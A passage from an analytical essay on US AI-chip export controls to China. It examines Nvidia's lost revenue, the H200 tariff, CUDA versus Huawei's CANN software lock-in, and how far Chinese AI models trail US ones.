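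| 2026 | $215.9 billion | | $19.7 billion (9%) |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $81.6 billion | | $4.6 billion (6%) |
| Quarter to July 2026 | $96.2 billion | | $7.9 billion (8%) |

The controls began in October 2022, late in Nvidia's 2023 financial year. Over the next two years, Nvidia's Chinese revenue roughly tripled, from $5.8 billion to $17.1 billion by billing address. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell because sales elsewhere grew faster, so the falling share is a poor measure of what the controls cost.

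Nvidia's revenue from China dipped in the 2023 financial year, then grew until the H20 ban. Customers headquartered in China accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2025 and 6% a year later. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2026) records no shipments of Hopper data-centre chips to China in the later quarter.

Licensed sales to China recovered to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026, before Nvidia stopped shipping. That was about 2% of its total revenue of $115.8 billion, which had grown by $19.6 billion since the previous quarter. Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion next quarter without any data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The forecast's margin of error is 3%, or $3.9 billion, which is more than the October quarter's licensed sales.

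### When is a missed sale a real loss?

If Nvidia can't make enough chips for everyone who wants them, it can sell a chip meant for China to someone else. Economists call the profit from the best alternative use of something its opportunity cost. Nvidia's true loss from a blocked sale is:

loss = profit from the blocked sale − profit from the best other use of the same capacity

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Nvidia could sell 100,000 chips in China for $30,000 each, and that each costs $12,000 to make. The sale would bring in $3 billion of revenue and $1.8 billion of profit. If the controls blocked it and Nvidia sold the same chips elsewhere for $27,000 each, its profit would be $1.5 billion. The table also shows what happens if the US government takes 25% of the price paid in China.

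| What Nvidia does when the sale is blocked | Loss with no government cut | Loss with a 25% cut |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the chips elsewhere for $27,000 | $0.3 billion | None: Nvidia gains $0.45 billion |
| Never makes them and leaves the capacity idle | $1.8 billion | $1.05 billion |
| Has already made them and can't sell them | $3.0 billion | $2.25 billion |

The same $3 billion of missed revenue can thus mean a loss of $3 billion, a small loss or even a gain.

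The H20 ban of April 2025 was close to the worst case in the table. Nvidia had already made or ordered the chips and had designed them around US limits that applied to few customers outside China. The $650 million sale outside China shows that some of the chips could be sold elsewhere, but the size of the write-off suggests that most had no obvious market there.

Making H200s probably leaves less capacity for Blackwell chips, because TSMC makes both with closely related processes and both use the same generation of memory. The H200 competes less directly for capacity with Rubin, which uses a newer process and newer memory, although memory companies can convert some of their production from one generation to the next.

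Comparing the H200 with the B300 gives a rough estimate of what Nvidia gives up by making H200s for China. The H200, at the $30,000 price assumed earlier, has one large die and 141 gigabytes of memory. The B300, which Epoch AI assumes sells for $40,000, has two large dies and 288 gigabytes.

| | Revenue per die | Revenue per gigabyte of memory |
|---|---|---|
| H200 in China, no tariff | $30,000 | $213 |
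| H200 in China, after a 25% tariff | $22,500 | $160 |
| B300 elsewhere, chip only | $20,000 | $139 |
| B300 elsewhere, with networking | $23,900 | $166 |

The last row adds 19% for networking equipment, which is the ratio of networking to computing revenue in Nvidia's 2026 financial year. Without the tariff, selling an H200 in China earns more revenue from scarce dies and memory than selling a B300 elsewhere. With the tariff, the two are about equal, so Nvidia would lose little by switching to Blackwell chips such as the B300. The figures are revenues, not profits, and modest changes in the assumed prices would change the ranking.

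All of this applies only while chips are scarce and other buyers can use them. In the summer of 2026 Nvidia reported supply constraints, and VectorShift's summary of its November 2025 earnings call describes cloud companies as sold out. But electricity and financing also came up on that call as limits, and a US company can't use the chips China was unable to buy if it has no building with the power to run them.

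Nvidia now spends heavily to remove those limits. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments at a planned data-centre site in Ohio. It has also committed $36 billion to renting capacity from cloud companies that buy its equipment, although this amount shrinks when other customers use the capacity. These arrangements suggest some of Nvidia's other sales carry risks that sales to a Chinese company paying for its own data centre might not have carried.

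Finished H200s are especially hard to sell to other buyers because most customers have moved on to newer chips. Worldwide Hopper sales were only about $2 billion in the quarter to October 2025, less than licensed sales to China alone a year later.

Over several years, Nvidia can also order more capacity. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. If factories expand enough to serve everyone, Chinese sales would add to Nvidia's other sales instead of replacing them. The opportunity-cost argument is therefore strong for a year of shortage but much weaker for a permanent exclusion from China, Huang's main worry.

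### What does the government take from permitted sales?

In August 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia and its rival AMD sell certain chips in China in return for 15% of the proceeds, but it had not published a regulation by late that month, according to Fortune. Nvidia made roughly $60 million from its H20 licences, so a 15% share would be only about $9 million.

For the H200, the US government raised its share of sales to 25% and collects it as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for inspection on their way from Taiwan to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the government chose an import tariff. If customs officials value the chips at their final selling price, the $2.4 billion of sales in the October quarter brought the government about $600 million.

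The tariff makes each sale worth more to the Treasury and less to Nvidia, which hasn't been able to pass the cost on to Chinese buyers. If a $100 sale brings Nvidia $60 of profit before tax, the government would normally collect about $10 at the company's 2026 tax rate of 16.5%. With the tariff, it collects $25 plus about $6 of tax on the remaining $35 of profit. The Treasury's income triples to about $31, while Nvidia's profit after tax falls from about $50 to $29.

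Under these terms, the tariff alone would raise $3.75 billion on Huang's $15 billion of sales, more than the $3 billion he said the country had lost in tax. That strengthens his point that the government loses money when permitted sales don't happen, though Beijing's limits on imports account for much of the revenue lost since August 2025.

### What did the rest of the country lose?

Other US companies lost sales too. AMD, which also makes AI chips, said in May 2025 that the new rules would reduce its revenue by $1.5 billion, according to Lim. That is a tenth of Huang's estimate for Nvidia. US manufacturers of chipmaking machines have also lost Chinese business, but because of separate controls on their equipment.

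Some of the missed revenue would have gone abroad. Nvidia spends about 25% of its revenue on making its products, and much of that goes to companies in Asia, such as TSMC. Foreign investors also own some of Nvidia's shares and so bear part of its losses. When a US company gets a chip originally meant for China, it gains computing power, a benefit that doesn't appear in Nvidia's accounts. One aim of the controls is to give US companies an advantage in compute.

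Huang told CNBC that access to China would create American jobs, but Lim doesn't report an estimate from him of how many. Most of the factory work on Nvidia's chips is done in Asia, so the US jobs at risk are mainly in design, software and sales. Nvidia has kept hiring for such work. Its spending on pay and benefits for researchers rose by 30% in the first half of its 2027 financial year, partly because it employed more of them. It might have hired more with full access to China, but there is no sign that it cut jobs because of the controls. The controls may have affected smaller suppliers differently.

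### Do missed sales shrink research budgets?

Losing Chinese sales could weaken the United States over time if it left US companies with less to spend on research. Designing a new chip costs about the same no matter how many chips a company sells. A company with more customers can spread that cost over more chips and afford to start the next design sooner. If Nvidia lost its Chinese sales to Huawei, Huawei would have more money for research and Nvidia would have less.

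So far, this hasn't happened to Nvidia. It spent $13.4 billion on research and development in the six months to July 2026, 62% more than a year earlier. The largest increase was in spending on its own computing infrastructure, which more than doubled.

Nvidia also has far more money than it chooses to spend on research. In the same six months it spent $46.1 billion on dividends and share buybacks, over three times its research budget. It returned another $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter to October, and its board authorized another $150 billion in buybacks. An extra billion dollars from China would more likely have gone to shareholders or investments than to research.

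Even if Nvidia set its research budget as a fixed share of revenue, the loss to research would be modest. Nvidia spent 9.1% of its revenue on research in the first half of the 2026 financial year, and 9.1% of Huang's $15 billion in lost revenue is about $1.4 billion. Nvidia's research spending rose by $5.1 billion over the following year, although it fell to 7.5% of revenue because revenue grew faster.

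The argument could become stronger if the AI boom slows. Three direct customers supplied 44% of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of its 2027 financial year, and if customers like these cut their orders, Chinese sales could help pay for research. The argument may already apply to companies with smaller profits, and economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York have found financial losses among US suppliers affected by export controls. Demanding customers also help a chip designer find faults and decide what to build next, and Nvidia's accounts can't show how much of that help it has lost.

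### Does "tens of billions" stand?

The controls have probably cost Nvidia tens of billions of dollars in revenue, but the total depends heavily on what it would otherwise have sold. Three simple assumptions about those sales give very different totals.

| Assumption about Nvidia's sales without the H20 ban | Period | Missed revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Total Chinese revenue stays at its 2025 financial-year level | January 2025 to July 2026 | $5.5 billion |
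| H20 sales continue at the early-2025 rate | April 2025 to October 2026 | $32 billion |
| Total Chinese revenue grows as fast as revenue elsewhere | January 2025 to July 2026 | $54 billion |

The $5.5 billion figure is too low if Chinese demand for AI chips was growing, which it almost certainly was. The $54 billion figure is probably too high, because Nvidia didn't have enough capacity to meet all that extra demand while also supplying its other customers. The $32 billion figure is net of the licensed sales Nvidia did make and equals about 7% of its revenue over the same period. None of the three includes what Nvidia lost from 2022 to 2024 by selling weaker chips in China than it could have.

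The US ban directly blocked only part of that $32 billion. At the earlier rate, Nvidia would have sold about $8 billion of H20s between April 2025 and August, when it received its first H20 licences. Nvidia estimated the loss at $10.5 billion by the end of July. After that, Beijing's restrictions were the main obstacle. The full $32 billion is a cost of the controls only if they led Beijing to turn against Nvidia's chips.

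Nvidia lost less in profit than in sales. At its usual margins, it would have earned about $20 billion before tax on the $32 billion of sales, and its loss was smaller if it sold some of the capacity to other customers. The US government would have collected a little over $3 billion in tax on that profit over 18 months. Huang's "tens of billions" therefore refers to Nvidia's lost sales, but American taxpayers probably lost only a few billion dollars.

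## Are Chinese developers leaving Nvidia's software?

Chinese developers are learning to use Huawei's chips, but they have not given up Nvidia's software. They have made the most progress in running finished models on Huawei's chips, while the leading labs still prefer Nvidia for training new ones. Huang expects that if Nvidia loses the Chinese market, lock-in will keep developers on a Chinese platform. Lock-in does exist, but it mainly makes programs run slower on a new chip, and engineers can recover much of the lost speed.

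### Where lock-in comes from

AI researchers rarely write chip instructions themselves. Most describe a model in PyTorch, an open-source framework, and several layers of software turn that description into instructions. Nvidia's layers are called CUDA, and Huawei's equivalent, first released in 2018, is CANN.

| Layer | What it does | For Nvidia's chips | For Huawei's chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software | Shares a finished model among many users | vLLM | vLLM with a Huawei plug-in |
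| Framework | Lets researchers describe and train a model | PyTorch | PyTorch with an adapter, torch_npu |
| Libraries | Supply ready-made routines for common operations | cuDNN, NCCL | aclNN, HCCL |
| Kernels | Carry out single operations on the chip | CUDA C++ | AscendC |

The PyTorch code for a multiplication is the same on either company's chips, so there is little lock-in at that level. Kernels are much harder to move because the programmer decides which data to copy into the chip's fastest memory and when, and the best choices depend on the chip's design.

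*Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a Chinese image model that its developers trained, tested and served entirely on Ascend chips. One added line redirected PyTorch's CUDA calls to Huawei's software, so the developers did not have to change every mention of CUDA in the model's code. But they had to rebuild part of the attention code, which relates parts of the input to each other, because it relied on a library that does not exist for Ascend. They also had to replace the kernel that runs the model's experts, and used a ready-made Huawei routine. This saved a step, because the Nvidia version had to convert the weights and keep a second copy before serving.

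The expert kernel they replaced was in Triton, a newer language from OpenAI. Triton lets a developer describe what happens to each block of data and leaves many memory details to a compiler, so a compiler for another chip can, in principle, reuse the same program. DeepSeek wrote most of the special kernels for its V4 model in a similar language, TileLang. These languages can spare developers a complete rewrite, but developers may still have to tune the code for the new chip. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) reports that when the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute trained V4 further on Ascend chips, the Triton kernels gave correct results but used the hardware poorly, so the institute's engineers rewrote several of them in AscendC.

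### How much speed does a move cost?

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TrainBridge*, measured the loss using programs from a public contest in which entrants compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100s. Each record-setting program is faster than the last. The researchers moved 27 of the first 50 to eight Ascend 910Cs, then had an AI coding agent tune them.

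| Program | Time on H100s | Time on 910Cs, first version | Time on 910Cs, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record 2 | 1,884 seconds | 3,696 seconds (2.0 times as long) | 2,337 seconds (1.2 times) |
| Record 50 | 128 seconds | 563 seconds (4.4 times) | 257 seconds (2.0 times) |
| Average of 27 records | | 4.0 times as long | 2.0 times |

Between these two records, the contestants made the program almost 15 times as fast on Nvidia's chips, but the same changes made it only 6.6 times as fast on Huawei's. Developers can therefore create lock-in without anyone intending it, by tuning their programs for the chips they have.

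Slower hardware explains little of the gap on Record 50. The 910C has about 76% of the H100's peak arithmetic speed, which alone would make the program take 1.3 times as long, but it took 4.4 times as long. A bigger factor is the compiler that PyTorch uses to combine small operations into larger ones. With it switched off, the H100s took 338 seconds instead of 128. Huawei's software could not compile the whole program.

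Chen and colleagues gave the agent the Nvidia program before and after compilation, so that it could look for the waste the compiler had removed in the Ascend version too. In one case, the program shifted some data by one position through a series of unnecessary copies, and the agent's rewrite made that operation five times as fast on the 910C. In 12 hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cut Record 50's time to 283 seconds with this guidance, compared with an average of 419 seconds without it.

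AI is therefore making it easier to leave CUDA, although it still writes CUDA much better than AscendC, which is rare in public code. *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026) cites tests in which models wrote a working kernel on the first attempt 44% to 53% of the time in CUDA and at most 2.1% of the time in AscendC. Models do better with more structure. *AscendCraft* (2026) has them write in a simpler language first and then translates the result, and 46% of its kernels ran at least as fast as PyTorch running without a compiler. Chen and colleagues' method needs a working Nvidia version to learn from, so a lab that relies on it has a reason to keep using CUDA.

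These experiments used small models on at most eight chips. Large models bring more trouble. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes serving two versions of DeepSeek's V4-Flash on 16 Ascend chips. Getting them working took twelve changes to Huawei's vLLM plug-in. One fault corrupted the model's output without causing a crash. Others stopped the service so often that a separate program had to check it every 30 seconds and restart it if necessary. The text version handled about four streams of requests at once, and its total output fell at six.

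Both versions eventually gave correct results, and Yu concluded that the hardware was capable but engineering time was the largest cost. Yu tested only one machine and one generation of the software, chose unusually demanding models and did not run the same work on Nvidia's chips. Huawei has probably fixed some of the faults since.

### Are half the world's AI developers in China?

Huang often supports his argument with the figure of 50%, but he uses it for two different groups. In the same Stratechery interview he said that "50% of the world's AI researchers are Chinese" and that China's market is "where 50% of the developers are". Only the second figure is about location, and Huang pointed out that many of the Chinese researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He also gave Patel both figures, and didn't cite a source in either interview.

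The figure for researchers resembles one from the Global AI Talent Tracker by MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About 47% had earned their first degree in China, but only 28% worked there, compared with 42% in the United States. If this is Huang's source, it supports a version of his first claim and contradicts the second, at least for that group in that year. China's share has probably risen since. Developers are a much larger group than conference authors and could be distributed differently.

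Even an accurate count of developers would be a poor measure of lock-in. A student who trains a model in PyTorch may never write any CUDA, and a few dozen kernel engineers at DeepSeek can make a chip usable for thousands of other people. A better measure would be how many important kernels and libraries exist only for Nvidia's chips, and how quickly Ascend versions follow.

### What have Chinese labs moved to Huawei's chips?

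Huawei has tried to make it easier to switch to CANN, its own software. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that CANN works with the PyTorch and TensorFlow frameworks and that Huawei offers tools for converting CUDA programs. In August 2025 the company announced that it would open CANN's source code, which would let outside developers find and fix bugs.

The release of DeepSeek-V4 on 24 April 2026 was the most visible sign of a move away from Nvidia's software. Nine days earlier, Huang had told Patel that if DeepSeek came out on Huawei first, it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation". Reuters reported that DeepSeek gave Huawei a version of V4 several weeks before the release but did not give one to US chipmakers. TrendForce wrote that V4 ran at launch on chips from Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer. Until then, only Nvidia's chips had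 supported new models without delay, and support on other companies' chips had typically taken months.

That support was for inference. Accounts differ on which chips DeepSeek used to train V4. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips. A senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's most advanced chips, but Reuters could not learn how the official knew. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes testing one technique, which hides the time that chips spend exchanging data, on both Nvidia and Ascend chips. The technique made general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast. The test does not show that DeepSeek trained the model on Ascend, and the code DeepSeek released for the technique was the CUDA version.

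eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026) notes that DeepSeek had never before included both companies' chips in the same tests. "Symbolic" is a fair description.

The evidence is better for post-training, in which developers adjust a model already trained on a very large amount of text. The Shenzhen institute post-trained V4-Pro, the larger version of V4, with 1.6 trillion weights, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The publicly available setup put only 11.67% of the chips' peak arithmetic to useful work. The institute raised this to 34.22% by dividing the model differently among the chips, overlapping calculation with communication and rewriting kernels.

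The institute's measurements also show why a new model can be slow on Ascend. V4 saves computation by attending to only selected parts of a long text. A kernel used to train this feature took 17% of the total calculation time, more than any other, while the chip's arithmetic units were mostly idle, waiting for data. An AI agent made that kernel up to 1.24 times as fast. New model designs can create such problems, and developers usually solve them first for Nvidia's chips because most start there.

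Some developers have gone further and trained whole models on Ascend, including Intern Lumina U2. *MindVL* (2025) describes another, whose developers built their own framework for the chips because adapting existing frameworks took a lot of work and reduced performance. These projects show that complete training runs on Ascend are possible, but not that a leading lab would choose the chips for its largest run.

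DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, without Nvidia. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Epoch judges Huawei's CANN software to be years behind Nvidia's CUDA and says that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia's chips when they can get them. The South China Morning Post reported after the release of DeepSeek's V4 that leading Chinese models still depended on advanced US chips for training. Many Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips abroad, so they can keep using CUDA even when they cannot import the hardware.

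### Would Chinese models carry Huawei's chips abroad?

Huang's forecast depends on popular Chinese models running best on Huawei's chips. Patel asked why an open model would stop running well on other chips. Huang asked him to suppose that its developers had optimised it for Huawei, and cited Nvidia's own success as evidence that models run best on the chips they were built for.

The measurements by Chen and colleagues support him up to a point. They also allow a rough test of his forecast, if moving from Ascend to Nvidia reduces speed as much as moving the other way. Allowing for the 910C's slower arithmetic, the Nvidia version of Record 50 was about 3.3 times as efficient as the first Ascend version and about 1.5 times as efficient as the tuned one. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, Nvidia's B300 provides 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950DT. So before being tuned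 for Nvidia's chip, a model built for Ascend would cost about the same to run on either. After tuning, it would cost less than half as much to run on Nvidia's.

Huang's argument is stronger for inference that depends mainly on memory bandwidth. At those prices, the two chips provide equal bandwidth per dollar, so even a small lasting slowdown on Nvidia's chip would favour Huawei. The 60% increase in the 950DT's price would roughly cancel out a 1.5-fold slowdown on Nvidia's chip.

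Customers would not have to do the tuning themselves. Once a lab publishes a model's weights, anyone can adapt it and share the code, and Nvidia has a strong incentive to do so for popular models. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes how engineers adapted V4-Flash even to an older line of AMD chips.

V4's design does not obviously favour Huawei either. *DeepSeek-V4* calculates that a chip can hide its communication time if it has one gigabyte a second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations a second. An H100 would need about 325 gigabytes a second and has 450, while an Ascend 950 would need about 165 and can send 1,000. Both meet the condition, so Huawei's faster links would bring no further benefit in this part of the model.

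Huang replied to Patel that the first version matters most to customers who lack engineers. He spoke of models working "out of the box" in the Middle East and the global south. This is his best argument, because many companies will never tune a kernel. But Yu's experience suggests Ascend does not yet offer them that convenience, even for a model that Huawei helped prepare. Huawei's overseas cloud service could provide it, since Huawei's engineers can do the tuning and customers only have to send requests.

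In July 2026, Huang responded to alarm about Kimi K3, a powerful and cheap model released by the Beijing developer Moonshot AI. "There's no scenario where China runs U.S. companies off the road," he said in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). But he has also argued that such models could help Chinese chips spread around the world. If there is "zero possibility" of China winning in this way, the long-term danger from the controls is smaller than he usually suggests.

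### Is AI computing like x86?

Huang's comparison of CUDA with x86 and Arm is only partly right. Companies usually sell x86 programs as finished machine instructions, which customers cannot easily convert for another processor. Thousands of software companies would have to release new versions before everyone could switch. An AI model is mostly weights, which are the same on every chip, plus a relatively small amount of code that a few skilled teams can convert for everyone else.

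Patel told Huang that five large cloud companies provide 60% of Nvidia's revenue and can afford to write their own kernels. He added that arguably two of the three best models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, were trained on Google's TPU chips. Huang replied that much of the cloud companies' Nvidia capacity serves outside customers, who want CUDA. He attributed all the growth in TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips to Anthropic, and said "there's only one Anthropic". Patel pointed out that OpenAI had deals with AMD and was building its own chip.

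Huang said Anthropic made that choice because Google and Amazon had invested billions of dollars in it early on, when Nvidia was not ready to. This weakens his case about China. If money and engineering help can bring a leading lab to a new platform, Huawei and Beijing can offer both to Chinese labs, whether or not Nvidia is allowed to sell in China.

His argument is stronger for smaller developers. They want their programs to run on as many computers as possible, and Huang says that several hundred million Nvidia chips are in use and that every major cloud has them. They also need software they can trust. When a program fails on Nvidia's platform, he says, the fault is more likely to be in the developer's code than in Nvidia's. Yu's repeated failures on Ascend show why that reliability matters. Huang adds that Nvidia's engineers can often double the speed of an AI lab's software, so even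 large customers benefit from their help.

### Would selling chips keep developers on CUDA?

Selling more Nvidia chips would probably keep some Chinese training on CUDA. It would have less effect on inference, which Beijing is steering towards Chinese chips. A lab that follows this policy trains with CUDA and serves its models with CANN, so it has to maintain code for both. More US licences would not change that unless Beijing also relaxed its policy.

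The controls may still be helping CANN to improve, and Epoch AI describes how this could work. Labs short of chips have a strong reason to get the most out of each one, and the controls push more of their work onto Ascend. Huawei can then fix the faults this work exposes in CANN and learn what future models will need from its chips. Chinese labs also tend to publish their methods, so others can reuse their improvements. Chinese developers had previously relied almost entirely on CUDA, even though CANN had been available since 2018. This is good evidence for Huang's claim that the controls encourage a rival platform, although Epoch AI says the process has only just begun.

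Nvidia's sales would slow that process only to the extent that Beijing let them replace work on Ascend. Beijing does allow developers to rent chips abroad, but the November 2026 rule threatens that access. If the rule works, labs that now train on Nvidia chips in Malaysia or Singapore will have to compete for the few H200s in China or train on Ascend. This newest control is therefore the most likely to push Chinese developers off CUDA.

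## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI models?

The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI models, but nobody has measured by how much. For most of 2026 the leading Chinese models were about four to eight months behind the leading US ones on broad tests. Huang is right that this is a small gap for labs with far fewer chips. But they might have done better with more chips, and until November 2026 they could rent abroad much of the computing power they could not import.

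### What would slowing look like?

A chip shortage can delay when a lab's models reach a given level of ability. It can also make the lab train fewer models or use less computation on each. Even if the lab produces an excellent model, it may lack the chips to run it for many users.

Tests of AI models mainly show how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 on Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips. The scores show how good V4 is, but not how many people DeepSeek could serve with the chips it has in China. That capacity may matter more to Beijing. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through industry and public services, not to build artificial general intelligence. The controls could hinder that plan even if Chinese models matched American ones on every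 test.

The controls may have delayed a Chinese model even if it performs well. If more chips would have let Moonshot release Kimi K3 in March 2026 instead of July, the controls delayed the model by four months.

A weak model doesn't prove that the controls worked either, because labs also differ in money, data and talent. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). McGuire says US cloud companies spend seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, mainly because the Chinese companies can't get enough chips. If he is right, the controls caused some of the spending gap.

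### How far behind are Chinese models?

An average of test scores treats easy and hard questions alike. Epoch AI and CAISI both use a method from school examinations, called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. In CAISI's version, the chance that a model solves a task is:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then finds the US model closest in ability to the Chinese model. The gap is the time between the two models' releases.

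US developers have made every leading model since 2023, according to Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. These figures start after the controls did, so they can't show whether the gap was smaller before October 2022.

The gap can also change quickly, depending largely on which lab released a model last. In July 2025 a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145 on the index, two points behind the best US model at 147. By December the US record was 154, while the newest models from Moonshot and DeepSeek still scored about 145, a gap of about nine points. Kimi K3 then raised the Chinese score to about 156 in July 2026, four or five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 160.

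CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading US models, and about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.5, led V4 by 460 points, so it would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 had an even chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own results made V4 look only about two months behind. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. V4 scored 90% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 96% for GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune their models for public tests, and questions from those tests may leak into the training data.

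CAISI isn't neutral, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reported a smaller gap for the next leading Chinese model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares GLM-5.2, which the Beijing developer Z.ai released in June, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December.

| Chinese model | Released | Basis of the estimate | Months behind |
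|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models, 2023 to 2025 | | Epoch AI | 7 on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | CAISI | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI | about 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis' index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

Both estimates for Kimi K3 come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) by scaling01, who had to calculate the first from early results. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, chooses how much weight to give each test in its index, and scaling01 calculates that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the total. This weighting makes the index a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability.

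Other measures also show the gap narrowing up to the summer of 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months between the best open and closed models from January to May 2026. Both figures are reasonable estimates of China's position because Chinese companies made the leading open models.

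### Has China caught up, or fallen back?

The Chinese model Kimi K3 beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites in tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Some commentators declared that China had caught up with the United States, but Kimi K3 was far behind in hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models tried to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached 28.5. In another test, the best US models took full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 never did. The gap in hacking matters more to the US government than website design because the stated aim of its export controls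 is mainly military.

Even so, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. A lead in hacking ability gives defenders a limited time to prepare.

Gaps in percentage points are especially easy to misread because they shrink automatically once every good model answers nearly all the questions. On one mathematics contest, for example, CAISI gave GPT-5.5 and V4 the same score, 96%. The Next Web reports that Stanford's AI Index put the US lead at 2.7% in March 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

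Changes in the tests can have the opposite effect, as Artificial Analysis' scores show.

| Date | Best Chinese score | Best US score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 54 | 60 | 6 |
| July 2026 | 57 | 60 | 3 |
| December 2026 | 47 | 65 | 18 |

The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) and the July scores from Artificial Analysis (2026). The company revised its index between those dates. Kimi K2.6 scored 54 in April and 44 in July, although the model had not changed.

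It revised the index again in late October. By December the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked only twelfth, according to the AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*. A Kimi model had ranked fourth on the previous version. 祁 thinks the new index is fairer because it includes more realistic software work, scientific research and unpublished questions. CAISI's results support that view, since V4 also did worst on tests of this kind. The 18-point gap is therefore probably a more accurate measure now than the three-point gap was in July. Comparing the two doesn't show how much the gap grew, because the tests changed as well as the models.

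If the gap did grow, the reason may be faster progress in the United States, which would widen the gap even if nothing slowed Chinese labs down. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, probably because AI was helping with the research.

Another limit of the usual measures, as scaling01 points out, is that they look backwards. They measure how long ago US labs had a model as good as China's best, whereas a forward-looking gap is the time China will need to match today's best US model. From the trend in July, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it. The backward-looking gap for Kimi K3 was only about five months. Both measures also count from release dates, and US labs sometimes hold back their strongest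 models for months.

### Have Chinese labs trained smaller models?

The shortage is clearer in the amount of computation Chinese labs use for training, which Epoch AI estimates as the total number of arithmetic operations.

| Model | Released | Training operations | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (United States) | March 2023 | 21 trillion trillion | 126 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | December 2024 | 3.4 trillion trillion | 137 |
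| GPT-5 (United States) | August 2025 | 66 trillion trillion | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max (China) | September 2025 | 15 trillion trillion | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 trillion trillion | 145 |

Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative. The score for DeepSeek-V3 belongs to an update from March 2025.

Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking with a fifth of the computation that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 more than two and a half years earlier. Yet the Chinese model was far better than GPT-4, and it scored the same as o4-mini, which OpenAI had released only seven months before.

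The computation used to train leading models worldwide has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire. Kimi K2 Thinking used only about 24% more than DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost a year earlier. Qwen3-Max used much more than either, but still less than GPT-4. This pattern is what a chip shortage would produce, but it doesn't prove that the controls were the cause, because a lab with plenty of chips might also choose small runs to save money.

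Chinese models have grown. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, up from one trillion in the company's previous models. Models divided into experts can grow without a matching increase in computation.

### Why were the controls a weak test?
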